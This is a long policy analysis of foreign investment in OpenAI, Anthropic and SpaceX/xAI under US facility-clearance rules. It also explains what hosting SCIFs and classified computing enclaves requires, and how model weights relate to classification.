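On the public evidence, no foreign state comes close to controlling OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, which has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. All three have foreign shareholders, but the founders hold most of the general votes at Anthropic and SpaceX, and a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. If only votes mattered, a board resolution would probably be enough mitigation at each company.

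Side letters, leases, loans and data-centre deals can give foreign investors power over an AI developer that their shares do not. Few of these contracts are public, which makes it harder to tell how much control an investor has.

### The main foreign stakes

| Developer | Foreign investor | Size and date | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SoftBank (Japan) | About 13%, for $64.6 billion; latest payment 1 October 2026 | Share class not public |
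| OpenAI | MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Size not public; first invested in October 2024 | Share class not public |
| Anthropic | GIC and Temasek (Singapore) | Sizes not public; both invested in May 2026 | Probably ordinary voting shares |
| Anthropic | MGX | Size not public; invested in May 2026 | Probably ordinary voting shares |
| Anthropic | Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | Size not public; invested in September 2025 | Probably ordinary voting shares |
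| Anthropic | Samsung and SK hynix (South Korea) | Sizes not public; invested in May 2026 | Share class not public |
| Anthropic | TSMC Partners (Taiwan) | Part of a $26 billion private sale in November 2026 | None |
| SpaceX, through xAI | QIA and MGX | Sizes not public; invested in January 2026 | Probably one vote per share |
| SpaceX, through xAI | Humain (Saudi Arabia) | $3 billion in February 2026 | Probably one vote per share |

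Any rights these investors have to a board seat, a board observer or a veto are not public.

The SoftBank figures come from the company's latest results. According to Sina's Chinese news report on those results, *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), SoftBank put its most recent $30 billion into OpenAI through its Vision Fund 2, in three equal payments in April, July and October 2026.

Less is public about the state funds. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, co-led Anthropic's May 2026 funding round with five other firms (GIC, 2026). The announcement also names MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, and Temasek, Singapore's other large state investor, as significant participants. Forge Global, a marketplace for private-company shares, lists GIC as an investor in the February 2026 round too. Fortune (2026) confirms that Anthropic's backers include sovereign funds from Singapore, Qatar and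 Abu Dhabi but does not report how much each owns.

### OpenAI

SoftBank's stake of about 13% is the largest publicly known foreign holding at any of the three developers, and is well above the 5% threshold for disclosure on the SF 328. It is close in size to the stake held by the imaginary developer's Japanese shareholder, whose board seat called for a security control agreement (SCA). Without a board seat, SoftBank would probably need only a board resolution.

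Investors cannot easily get a seat on OpenAI's board by voting, because only the OpenAI Foundation appoints the board (Pritchard, 2026). That power does not depend on having the largest stake. Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* puts the foundation's stake at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%. Both percentages date from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, so new shares issued since then have probably reduced them.

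The foundation is an American nonprofit, so its control is not foreign influence. DCSA would still have to decide how to treat the foundation, which has power over the company because it can replace the whole board. The simplest solution would probably be to exclude the foundation from access to classified information, as DCSA does with most parent companies. DCSA would also want to know the citizenship of the foundation's directors and whether any of them work for a foreign investor.

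#### SoftBank's influence outside the boardroom

An investor can gain influence without a board seat, as SoftBank's investment in OpenAI shows. When SoftBank agreed in 2025 to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI, it kept the right to cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete its restructuring by the end of the year. OpenAI met the deadline and may well have restructured anyway, but the possible loss of $20 billion was a strong incentive. A reviewer would want to know whether later agreements contain similar terms.

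SoftBank is also becoming a supplier to OpenAI. *OpenAI Is SoftBank's Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* (Singh, 2026) reports that SoftBank has committed billions of dollars to data centres that OpenAI is expected to use. If OpenAI came to depend on them, SoftBank could pressure the company as its landlord in ways that it could not as a shareholder.

OpenAI also has a financial interest in a SoftBank company. The News International's *OpenAI receives $5.5B in SB Energy warrants ahead of SoftBank IPO* (August 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that SB Energy, SoftBank's power and data-centre company, had issued OpenAI warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) worth an estimated $5.5 billion. SB Energy operates in the United States, but it would count as a foreign person for as long as SoftBank controlled it. OpenAI would therefore have to disclose the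 arrangement. If it exercised enough of the warrants, it might also have to answer "yes" to the question about owning 10% of a foreign business. Although the warrants give SoftBank no direct power over OpenAI, OpenAI has a financial reason to keep SB Energy successful, which could make it less willing to take its business elsewhere.

SoftBank has also borrowed against its investment in OpenAI, which complicates matters further. *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that SoftBank had offered banks a corporate guarantee after talks on an earlier version of the loan stalled. By November, according to Singh, SoftBank had raised the $10 billion, with safeguards for the lenders tied to its OpenAI shares.

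The loan is SoftBank's debt, so OpenAI would not report it as its own. But DCSA would have good reason to ask who could end up with the shares if SoftBank defaulted. SoftBank valued its whole holding at $99.6 billion, so at that price lenders could recover $10 billion by taking roughly a tenth of it, or 1.3% of OpenAI. They could need far more shares if OpenAI's value had collapsed, which is also when SoftBank would be most likely to default.

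SoftBank's own backers matter too, because reviewers trace ownership to the ultimate owners. Any Saudi interest in OpenAI through SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 is probably small or nonexistent, because SoftBank financed that fund mostly with its own money. Some people assume that Saudi Arabia indirectly owns part of OpenAI because its Public Investment Fund (PIF) was the largest outside investor in the first Vision Fund.

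#### MGX and the next funding round

MGX's stake in OpenAI could soon grow. EconoTimes' *Reuters: SoftBank, MGX Discuss Joining OpenAI's $30 Billion Round* (2026) relays an October report, based on one unnamed source, that SoftBank and MGX were discussing joining a $30 billion round that could value OpenAI at more than $1.4 trillion. Even if MGX supplied the entire $30 billion, it would gain only about 2% of the company.

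A holding of that size would not bring Abu Dhabi near control, whatever it already owned, unless the holding came with unusual rights. The most important of these would be a say in choosing the chief executive. OpenAI would also have to count MGX's shares together with any that Mubadala or another Abu Dhabi state investor held.

A special board resolution is probably the best fit for OpenAI as a whole. It could bind the company to keep SoftBank, SB Energy and MGX away from classified work, both as suppliers and as shareholders. If SoftBank turned out to have a right to appoint a director, DCSA would normally require an SCA instead. A right to send an observer is a harder case, because an observer can't vote but attends board meetings and hears how directors reach decisions. DCSA might accept a resolution that kept the observer out of discussions of government work, or it might ask for more.

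### Anthropic

Anthropic's foreign investors have less voting power than their money would suggest. The company listed its shares in November 2026, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes what it calls a "novel" governance structure with several classes of stock:

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public and most financial investors | One per share; 49.9% of the general vote in total |
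| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

Anthropic created the trust, which is run by financially disinterested trustees, to keep the company to its public mission. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote elects the other three. The founders have a majority of the general vote, so ordinary shareholders cannot elect any director against the founders' wishes, even if every foreign and American investor votes together.

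This makes control by a foreign state very unlikely. GIC, Temasek, MGX and QIA could all increase their holdings several times over without gaining a board seat. TSMC Partners, an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker, has no vote on general matters because it bought Class N shares. Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. A state fund could therefore acquire voting shares by buying from Amazon or Google, but the founders would still have 50.1% of the votes.

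#### Whether any state owns 5%

A state with little power over Anthropic might still own enough of its stock to require a "yes" on the SF 328. The 5% threshold applies to each class of stock separately, and to the combined holdings of investors from one country. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic's stock, all of it Class N, so Class A can make up no more than about 72%. If investors from one country held 3.6% of the company in Class A shares, they would therefore own at least 5% of that class.

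*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) values the two companies' holdings at more than $300 billion. At the offering price, the whole company was therefore worth roughly $1.1 trillion, and this 3.6% stake would be worth about $39 billion.

Early investors could have reached that figure with much less money, because Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion just over a year later. Abu Dhabi may be the most likely to have done so. In March 2024, when Anthropic was worth a small fraction of its later valuation, a Mubadala-owned company agreed to buy about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. If Abu Dhabi kept those shares and MGX added to them, the combined holding could be near the threshold.

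Singapore's stake in Anthropic is harder to estimate. Forge Global lists a $15.2 billion tranche in the February 2026 round, at a valuation of $380 billion. That tranche was about 4% of the company, and GIC was one of many investors in it. But GIC and Temasek have also invested at other times, and Anthropic would have to add their holdings together.

TSMC Partners almost certainly owns less than 5% of Class N. Google, AMD and Broadcom paid about $13.5 billion of the $26 billion private sale. Even if TSMC Partners had paid the remaining $12.5 billion or so, which it did not, its shares would have made up only about 4% of a class worth more than $300 billion.

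#### The founders, trustees and employees

A reviewer might reasonably spend more time on Anthropic's founders than on its sovereign-fund investors. The founders' company decides the general vote, so DCSA would ask about the citizenship of all seven members. If a founder is not a US citizen, Anthropic might have to disclose that person's share of the founders' voting power, even though the founder represents no foreign government or investor. One such founder out of seven would hardly amount to foreign control, but that could depend on how the seven make decisions and whether any has a veto.

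If Anthropic sought a facility clearance for the whole company, co-founders Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei would normally both need personnel clearances, because he is chief executive and she chairs the board.

The trustees raise a similar question because they elect most of Anthropic's board. DCSA might therefore count them as key management personnel, whom the company must clear or formally exclude. Exclusion seems more sensible, since trustees have no obvious need for classified information. The trustees choose their own successors, and four people held the trust's five positions when Anthropic published its final prospectus. A foreign trustee would require more thought, because he or she would share the power to select a majority of the directors, a power that no foreign investor in the company is known to have.

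Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will have more power once enough founders leave. If DCSA bases a clearance decision on the founders' control, it might need to revisit that decision after several founders leave. It might also want to know how many of the employees' votes belong to foreign citizens, although employees from dozens of countries are unlikely to act together for any one government.

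#### Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. According to Zinner, its suppliers have contractual rights over when it can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. As he notes, this doesn't show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

This dependence is remarkable, but the suppliers that Zinner names as both investors and sellers of computing power or chips (Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft) are all American. FOCI covers only foreign power, so Google could have far more influence over Anthropic than any Gulf state and still not concern DCSA under these rules. Foreign companies further down the supply chain would be exceptions. For example, if a Gulf fund owned a data centre that an American supplier leased to Anthropic, Anthropic would have to consider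 what the fund could do if the rent went unpaid.

A board resolution would probably be enough to mitigate Anthropic's foreign ownership. DCSA might prefer a special resolution because the foreign chipmakers are potential suppliers as well as investors. An SCA would be likely only if a foreign investor had a contractual right to board representation that is not apparent from the share classes.

### SpaceX and xAI

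Foreign investors in xAI became investors in SpaceX when the two companies merged on 2 February 2026. xAI had named QIA and MGX among the investors in its $20 billion round a month earlier. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's PIF, put $3 billion into the same round and later announced that its holding had become SpaceX shares.

Humain's investment in xAI shows how much a merger can dilute a state's stake. The merger with SpaceX valued xAI at about $250 billion and the combined company at about $1.25 trillion. At those values, Humain's $3 billion was a little over 1% of xAI but only about a quarter of 1% of the combined company.

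Elon Musk's voting power gives these stakes even less influence over who controls the company. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), he expected to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the June 2026 stock-market listing, largely through Class B shares with ten votes each. Class B holders elect a majority of the board, and Musk can also decide the remaining seats as long as he has most of the combined votes. A Gulf fund with Class A shares could not elect a director without his support.

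SpaceX already did classified work before its merger with xAI. If xAI's foreign investors were a material change to SpaceX's existing record, SpaceX would have had to send DCSA an updated SF 328. Whether it did so is not public. A board resolution would ordinarily be enough for such passive holdings, although DCSA might also have wanted to deal with the earlier investors with Chinese and Russian addresses.

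#### Dependence on one person

Founder control largely removes the risk that foreign shareholders will outvote American ones, but it makes the company's clearance depend heavily on the founder. Musk is chief executive and chair, two positions that normally require a personnel clearance. iTiger's *Elon Musk and SpaceX Face Federal Reviews*, a repost of a December 2024 news report, says he held a Top Secret clearance through SpaceX. It also describes federal reviews of whether he and the company had followed the rules for reporting foreign travel and other matters.

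The outcome of those reviews is not public. If Musk lost his clearance, SpaceX would have to change its leadership or negotiate some other arrangement to remain eligible. The government might find it very hard to insist on either, because it relies on SpaceX for so many launches.

#### Pressure from foreign governments

SpaceX has already faced pressure from a foreign state that was not a shareholder. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court froze the Brazilian assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, because of alleged legal violations by the social network X. SpaceX, which launches American spy satellites, did not own X at the time. It does now, so a dispute over posts on X could more easily affect SpaceX.

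Starlink gives many other governments some leverage over SpaceX. The company needs their permission to provide its satellite service to mobile phones, and it has partnerships for that service with operators in about 30 countries. Most of this is ordinary telecommunications regulation. A reviewer would probably worry more about a country where SpaceX earned a large share of its revenue and the government had a history of using licences to make unrelated demands.

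### Likely answers on the SF 328

All three developers would almost certainly have to answer "yes" to several questions. The table gives likely answers based on public information, and the companies' confidential contracts could change some of them.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceX, including xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign ownership of 5% or more of a class | Yes, because of SoftBank | Possible, especially for Abu Dhabi or Singapore | Unclear; Humain's known stake is far too small |
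| Ownership of 10% or more of a foreign business | Yes, through overseas subsidiaries | Yes, through overseas subsidiaries | Yes, through overseas subsidiaries |
| Foreign directors or managers | Depends on citizenship | Depends on citizenship | Depends on citizenship |
| Foreign power over appointments or decisions | Depends on SoftBank's and MGX's contracts | Depends on contracts and on the founders' and trustees' citizenship | Unlikely through shares; contracts not public |
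| Foreign contracts and arrangements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign debts or obligations | Likely, if SoftBank's companies lease it data centres | Depends on lenders and landlords | Depends on lenders |
| Foreign revenue | Probably yes | Probably yes | Probably yes |
| Managers or directors with foreign roles | Depends on outside positions | Depends on outside positions | Depends on outside positions |

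The answers on foreign revenue are less worrying than they look, because much of that revenue probably comes from many subscribers, none of whom has much power over the developer.

A single foreign customer that supplied 5% of revenue would matter more, but that threshold becomes harder to reach as a developer grows. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. At that rate, one foreign customer would have to spend nearly $3.4 billion a year to reach 5%. A state could come close by buying AI services for its whole government, but most companies could not.

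Data-centre partnerships fall under contracts and perhaps debts, and they could matter more than either revenue figure. MGX, SoftBank, Oracle and OpenAI were the first equity backers of Stargate, a project to build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. OpenAI and SoftBank are also involved in a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Its main local partner is G42, an Emirati technology company that Mubadala has backed. xAI and Humain agreed in November 2025 to build a data centre in Saudi Arabia.

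At an American site, a reviewer would mainly want to know who owns the building and whether a foreign investor could interrupt service. At a site in the Gulf, the state could also control the electricity supply, the permits and physical access to the machines. A developer could reduce the risk to its government work by keeping that work off the foreign site, but the host state could still threaten the developer's large investment there.

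### Classified contracts and contracting subsidiaries

Contracts show that all three developers have supplied AI for classified use, but they do not always show which legal entity, if any, holds a facility clearance.

| Developer | Documented classified work | Contracting entity | Facility clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A contract for its deployment on classified networks | OpenAI Public Sector LLC for its 2025 Pentagon prototype contract | Not publicly confirmed |
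| Anthropic | Models for classified settings, most of which the Pentagon has since replaced | Unclear | Not publicly confirmed |
| SpaceX and xAI | Military and intelligence satellites; an agreement to put AI on classified networks | SpaceX for the 2026 network agreement | SpaceX confirms that some contracts require one; xAI's own status is unclear |

OpenAI's case is the best documented. Biddle obtained records that include one contract covering OpenAI's classified network deployment, and he was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies. When the Defense Department announced OpenAI's prototype contract in 2025, it named OpenAI Public Sector LLC as the recipient.

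A subsidiary of this kind could hold the clearance while its parent was excluded, although DCSA would still consider SoftBank's stake in the parent. The subsidiary's existence does not prove that it has a clearance, since companies also set up subsidiaries for tax, liability and accounting reasons.

The prototype contracts suggest that the developers worked closely with the government. Biddle reports that all four developers' agreements provide for a two-way exchange of information with it. These terms do not prove that the developers held clearances, because the government heavily redacted many of the documents, and the exchange could have involved only unclassified information or taken place through another cleared contractor.

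Anthropic's future in this market is less certain. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that a federal court in California ruled in August 2026 that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against the company by designating it a supply chain risk. The ruling removed a legal obstacle, but in September the Pentagon was still moving its classified work to other vendors. Anthropic would need a sponsor for any new clearance, and civilian or intelligence agencies may be more willing than the Pentagon to sponsor it.

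SpaceX has by far the longest record of classified work. Warren and Kim note that its customers include the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites, and that SpaceX is often the government's only supplier. The Pentagon's May 2026 agreement for AI on classified networks was with SpaceX rather than xAI, so xAI's engineers may be working under the clearance of its parent, SpaceX. If xAI remains a separate legal entity and its own employees need classified information, xAI would normally need its own clearance.

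### The argument over Gulf investment

Some critics of Gulf investment object that it rewards authoritarian governments. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, says Anthropic applied a double standard by arguing in a May 2026 policy paper that democracies must lead in AI while Abu Dhabi owned part of the company. This is a serious ethical criticism, but under FOCI rules, whether an investor's government is democratic matters only to the extent that it affects the security risk.

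The other objection is that the money gives Gulf states leverage, which matters more because some of them have close ties to China. For example, Abu Dhabi's state-backed telephone company, e&, has worked with the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. A critic might worry that a Gulf investor would pass valuable information about an American model to a Chinese partner, or press a developer to put its best technology in a country where Chinese companies also operate.

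Developers can argue that a small, passive stake gives an investor no control. The voting arrangements at Anthropic and SpaceX strongly support this argument. MGX could not choose Anthropic's directors or overrule Musk at SpaceX even if it bought many more shares, and owning shares does not by itself entitle the Gulf funds to model weights or research plans. The same is probably true at OpenAI because the foundation appoints the board, although the investors' contracts matter more there.

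Investors can have leverage over a company without controlling it. In a memo to Anthropic's staff that leaked in July 2025, Dario Amodei acknowledged that the implicit promise of investing in later rounds could give Gulf states some "soft power" over the company. He proposed taking purely financial investment and refusing if the investors asked for anything else. Refusing would be harder for a developer that badly needed its next funding round and had no other investor of the same size.

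Anthropic now looks better placed to refuse such requests. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the listing, and the company expected to keep about $117 billion more from the share sales. It can also sell new shares on the stock market. Its computing commitments are several times larger than its cash, so it may need to raise money again, but it is unlikely to need any single Gulf fund.

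OpenAI may be more exposed, because it was still discussing a large private funding round with MGX in October 2026. If MGX is also a partner in data centres that OpenAI wants to use, OpenAI would have two reasons to avoid offending it. No public evidence shows that MGX has made improper demands.

There is also a strategic case for accepting the money. Supporters of closer ties argue that Gulf states will spend heavily on AI anyway, and that partnerships with American companies give the US government some influence over where the chips go and who can use them. If American developers turned the Gulf funds away, those funds might invest more in Chinese companies. The US government has largely accepted this argument. It announced an AI partnership with the United Arab Emirates in May 2025 and has encouraged Emirati investment in American industry.

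That policy would not decide a clearance case, because DCSA has to assess the particular company's contracts and the classified information it would handle, and a friendly government can still spy. For these three developers, the shareholdings look fairly easy to mitigate with board resolutions. The data-centre agreements deserve closer attention, because a Gulf partner that a resolution excludes from classified work could still threaten to delay a data centre the developer urgently needs.

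## Whether a foreign-invested AI company can host classified rooms and computing

A foreign-invested AI company can host classified rooms and computers on its own premises, and the foreign shareholdings at OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX would probably not prevent those companies from doing so. A company whose foreign ownership requires only a board resolution or a security control agreement (SCA) faces no special limit on the classified information it may store. The bigger obstacles, which American-owned companies also face, are that a government agency has to need the space and the company has to build and staff it to government standards.

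Foreign ties matter more for classified computing than for classified rooms, because a developer can decide who enters its offices but often rents computing power in buildings that other companies own and run.

### The five requirements

A developer that wants to keep sensitive compartmented information (SCI) at its offices must meet five requirements:

1. It holds a facility clearance at a high enough level, which for SCI normally means Top Secret.
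2. Its FOCI mitigation is in force, including any supplements that DCSA requires.
3. It has safeguarding approval for classified material that it stores outside the accredited room.
4. An agency sponsors the room because a contract or agreement requires the developer to work with SCI there.
5. An accrediting official approves the finished room.

A developer that wants to store only Secret documents needs to meet only the first three requirements, and a Secret clearance is enough. A developer under a special security agreement (SSA) usually also needs a national interest determination before it can receive SCI. Without one, it might be able to store Secret documents but have no use for a SCIF.

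Safeguarding approval for a few Secret documents need not be very demanding. The developer buys a government-approved safe and gives the combination only to cleared employees. Under the eCFR text, it must also check at the end of each working day that staff have locked everything away. It needs a system to deter people from carrying classified material in or out without permission. The government may require the developer's facility security officer to take a course on managing these safeguards within six months of the approval. Server racks and other equipment too large for a safe can go in a "closed area", a room that meets separate protection standards.

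### What a SCIF requires

Intelligence Community Directive 705, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2010, allows people to store, use, discuss and process sensitive compartmented information only in accredited facilities. Its technical specifications cover construction as well as the finished room.

The company should not start building until the accrediting official has approved the concept. A construction security plan then sets out who may work on the site and how the company will stop anyone from hiding a listening device in the walls. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that would show signs of a break-in and block enough sound that people outside cannot understand a conversation. Air ducts large enough for a person to crawl through need bars or a similar barrier.

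The main entrance needs a government-approved lock, and an alarm system protects the room when it is empty. Only people with approved access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) may enter alone. Anyone else needs an escort, and the occupants must put classified material out of sight before the visitor enters. People normally leave phones and smartwatches outside.

Computers and cables also give off faint electromagnetic signals that an eavesdropper can sometimes turn back into readable data. The government calls protection against this kind of eavesdropping TEMPEST. A government-certified specialist reviews the equipment, the distance to the nearest uncontrolled space and the local threat, then recommends countermeasures such as power-line filters or, for some rooms, shielding. A developer whose foreign investor rents the floor below is likely to face more questions about shielding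 than one with a building to itself.

The head of an intelligence agency, or an official they designate, accredits the room. The Defense Intelligence Agency has long done this for most defence contractors, while the NSA and the National Reconnaissance Office accredit rooms for their own programmes. Other agencies normally accept an existing accreditation, so several agencies can share a room once one of them has sponsored it. Special access programmes have their own facilities, which the officials responsible for those programmes approve.

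The developer therefore has to satisfy two sets of officials. DCSA might accept a board resolution as sufficient mitigation for a Gulf fund's 4% stake, but the accrediting official might still object to the proposed room because the fund has an office in the same building.

### Comparing a reading room, an office and an enclave

The difficulty depends greatly on what the developer wants to do with classified information.

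| | Reading room | Office for a security team | Computing enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Occasional briefings | Daily work with intelligence reports | Running or training models on classified data |
| Classified material kept there | None, if officials take their documents away | Documents and probably a classified terminal | Disks, model copies, prompts and outputs |
| Main difficulty | Persuading an agency that the room is necessary | Finding cleared staff and a contract that requires them | Building secure space with enough power, cooling and chips |
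| Effect of a small foreign stake | Slight | Moderate | Possibly large, if the investor also has an interest in the data centre |

#### A reading room for briefings

If an official brings the documents and takes them away afterwards, the developer stores nothing and needs no safeguarding approval. A Secret briefing could take place in an ordinary meeting room, as long as no uncleared person could see or overhear it. An SCI briefing needs an accredited room even if nothing stays overnight. ICD 705's specifications include a category for this, the "secure working area", where people may handle and discuss SCI but not store it.

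A company that spends billions of dollars on data centres can therefore manage the construction, but finding a sponsor is harder. An agency that plans to brief a developer five times a year has little reason to accredit and inspect a room when the developer's cleared staff could visit a government building instead.

Foreign ownership changes little here. The rule against sharing premises covers a foreign parent and its affiliates. The imaginary developer's 12% Japanese shareholder is neither, because the NISPOM defines an affiliate in terms of control. If the Japanese corporation's stake rose to 55%, it would become the parent, and the developer generally could not put the room at an address the two companies shared.

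Many developers would use a subsidiary for classified work and might want to put its reading room in the parent company's headquarters. They can do this if the parent is American, even if it has foreign shareholders. The NISPOM allows a parent and subsidiary at the same site to share security services under a written agreement if the responsible agency approves.

#### An office for a cleared security team

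A developer worried about espionage would get more from an office where a small team could read intelligence reports every day and compare them with activity on the company's own networks. OpenAI's *Head of Industrial Security* (2025), a job notice from August, describes a similar arrangement. The person hired would manage secure facilities, liaise with the government to ensure "timely awareness of potential threats," and pass information securely to the relevant internal teams.

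Such an office needs storage and probably an authorised terminal on a government network. The agency that runs the network must agree to connect the terminal.

The developer also needs enough cleared people to staff the office, but it cannot get clearances for extra security staff just in case. Under the eCFR text, a contractor must limit its requests to the minimum number of employees it needs for efficient operation, and may not build up a "cache of cleared employees". If the contract justified clearances for ten analysts, the other security staff would have to work from what those analysts could tell them in unclassified form.

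This limits the office's value. Suppose a report reveals that a foreign intelligence service has recruited a particular engineer. The team could not simply suspend the engineer's network access and tell an uncleared manager why. It would have to ask the agency for wording it could use outside the room, and the agency might refuse to protect its source. The office would still help because, if the agency allowed it, the analysts could quietly look for unclassified evidence of the same activity.

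Foreign ownership adds some work, mainly the separate networks and technology control plan that come with an SCA. A company with only a board resolution does not automatically need such a plan, although DCSA can require one. In either case, the classified terminal has no connection to the company's ordinary network, so information is more likely to leak through unclassified notes, calendars and chat messages that reveal what the team is investigating. The developer would be wise to keep these off any system the investor's staff can use.

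#### A classified computing enclave

An enclave is a group of computers separated from outside networks. A developer can put its models on classified networks without hosting an enclave, because its engineers can install the models on computers at the customer's site.

xAI's *Member of Technical Staff*, a job notice that closed by April 2026, gives an unusually detailed account of how this works:

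1. Uncleared engineers prepare the software on ordinary computers and add a digital signature.
2. The software enters the classified site on physical media or through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction.
3. A cleared engineer inside checks the signature, installs the software and runs acceptance tests. If the tests fail, the engineer restores the earlier version.
4. The engineer scans the computers for insecure settings and documents the results for the officials who authorise the system.

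When a model malfunctions, uncleared colleagues can advise through approved channels, but the cleared engineer does the work. The job involves up to 75% travel to classified computing sites and includes training the customer's operations staff. This suggests that the computers are mostly on customers' premises, although the notice doesn't rule out xAI having classified sites of its own.

A developer might still want its own enclave if it had to train a model on classified data and the government did not have enough chips. It might also prefer to let officials test an unreleased model on its premises instead of sending them the weights. Either would be a much larger undertaking than an office. The developer would need to fit power, cooling and high-speed networking into a secure building, and the accrediting official would need to examine each cable or pipe that crosses the perimeter. War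 on the Rocks (2025) published an estimate that data centres able to withstand determined states take years to build. A small enclave for testing could be much quicker to build, especially in an existing secure building.

The government may reduce the need for developers to host enclaves. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a plan within 90 days for giving national security agencies enough advanced computing, including new AI facilities with high security requirements. It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system that the military depends on. A developer that owned the building, the chips and the model would have more ways to interfere like this than one that delivered software to a government site. Contract terms could deal with this risk, but a cautious agency might prefer to own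 the computers.

### Data centres with foreign owners

Suppose the Japanese corporation that holds 12% of the imaginary developer also owns 30% of a data-centre company in Texas, and the developer wants to put an enclave in one of that company's buildings. The rule against sharing premises would again not ordinarily apply, but DCSA could still object.

If the data-centre company's technicians had to work inside the classified hall and could see classified information, their employer would need a facility clearance. DCSA would then review that company's foreign ownership separately, and the Japanese corporation's 30% stake in it would matter more in that review than the corporation's 12% stake in the developer. The developer could avoid the need for this clearance by using its own cleared staff for all work inside the hall, while the data-centre company supplied power and cooling from outside.

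That would protect the information, but the landlord could still interrupt the work. A data centre full of AI chips overheats quickly without cooling. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guidance, warns that attackers may target cooling systems and building-management software as well as the servers. It cites an October 2026 attack on refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets, which forced affected shops to throw away stock. A foreign part-owner with remote access to a data centre's cooling could cause similar damage without seeing any classified data.

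FOCI covers this risk because its definition includes harm to the performance of a classified contract. The developer could ask for separate cooling controls, keep the foreign owner's staff out of the systems that run them, and arrange for a second site to take over the most important work. If the landlord refused, the developer would probably have to choose another building.

CFIUS might also examine the building's ownership. WilmerHale advises data-centre developers to check whether a site is near listed military installations, because proximity can bring a property deal under CFIUS review. It also warns that even minority foreign stakes may attract scrutiny.

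Developers can reduce these problems by running their own data centres. A company that controls the building can more easily keep a foreign investor's staff out of part of it. Anthropic's *Data Center Security Engineer*, a job notice from about April 2026, describes the company as moving from renting cloud computing to operating its own on a large scale. The engineer's team is responsible for everything from the physical building through each machine's startup. The notice concerns Anthropic's ordinary computing and does not mention classified work.

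#### Sites abroad

A developer could not put a classified enclave in an ordinary commercial data centre in the Gulf, because the NISPOM bars contractors from storing classified material abroad at sites outside US government control. An enclave on an American military base in the region might be possible, but the base would then be the host.

A developer with no foreign investors would face the same restriction. A site abroad may also be in physical danger. In March 2026, drones hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to WilmerHale.

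The facility clearance rules do not apply to unclassified weights that a developer keeps at a Gulf site, even if a copy of the same model runs on a Secret network in Virginia. Export controls may still apply to those weights.

### Why an enclave does not make weights classified

Putting a commercial model in a classified enclave does not by itself make its weights classified. Classification applies to information, and only a government official with written authority can make an original decision to classify it.

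A government official's power to classify a company's own information is limited. Under the NISPOM, information that a contractor develops outside a classified contract can be classified only if it meets two conditions. It must incorporate classified information that the contractor had already received, and it must either have been produced for the government or be at least partly owned or controlled by the government. Model weights that a developer trained on public and commercial data would ordinarily meet neither condition, however dangerous they might be.

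The copy of the weights inside the enclave still needs protection. Staff generally have to treat a disk from a Secret computer as Secret until someone has reviewed it, because other data may be on it. The developer could not take the copy back to its research laboratory without that review. The original weights outside the enclave would remain unclassified, and uncleared researchers could keep improving them.

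The position changes if the developer trains the model further on classified documents. Employees who paraphrase, restate or generate classified information in a new form must apply classification markings to it. The rule is an awkward fit for weights, since nobody can read a document directly out of them. But models can sometimes reproduce parts of their training data, so the agency would almost certainly tell the developer to treat the new weights as classified at the same level as the documents.

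When a classified contract ends, the contractor must return the material that the government provided or was due to receive. Unless the agency objects, the contractor may keep copies for two years, or longer if the agency agrees that the contractor still needs them. A developer that mixed classified training data into its main model could therefore lose the use of that model. The sensible approach is to train a separate copy inside the enclave and keep it there.

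Nuclear weapons information is an exception to the usual limit on classifying private work. Under its rules, the Energy Department can classify some nuclear information that a company generated without government help. If a model could produce a workable weapon design, the department might try to classify such outputs. It is much less clear whether it could treat the model's weights as Restricted Data.

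A developer also can't use classification to protect its own weights from spies, because an agency would have no obvious reason to sponsor an enclave that held only a company's private property. The developer can copy the design of a classified facility, including its separate networks and guarded rooms, without a clearance. The government would not accredit the facility, but the developer could employ anyone the law allowed and would not need DCSA's approval of its investors.

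### Evidence that developers are building classified space

Job notices are the best public evidence of what developers are doing. They show a company's plans and whom it is hiring, but a company can advertise for someone to build a SCIF and never get it accredited.

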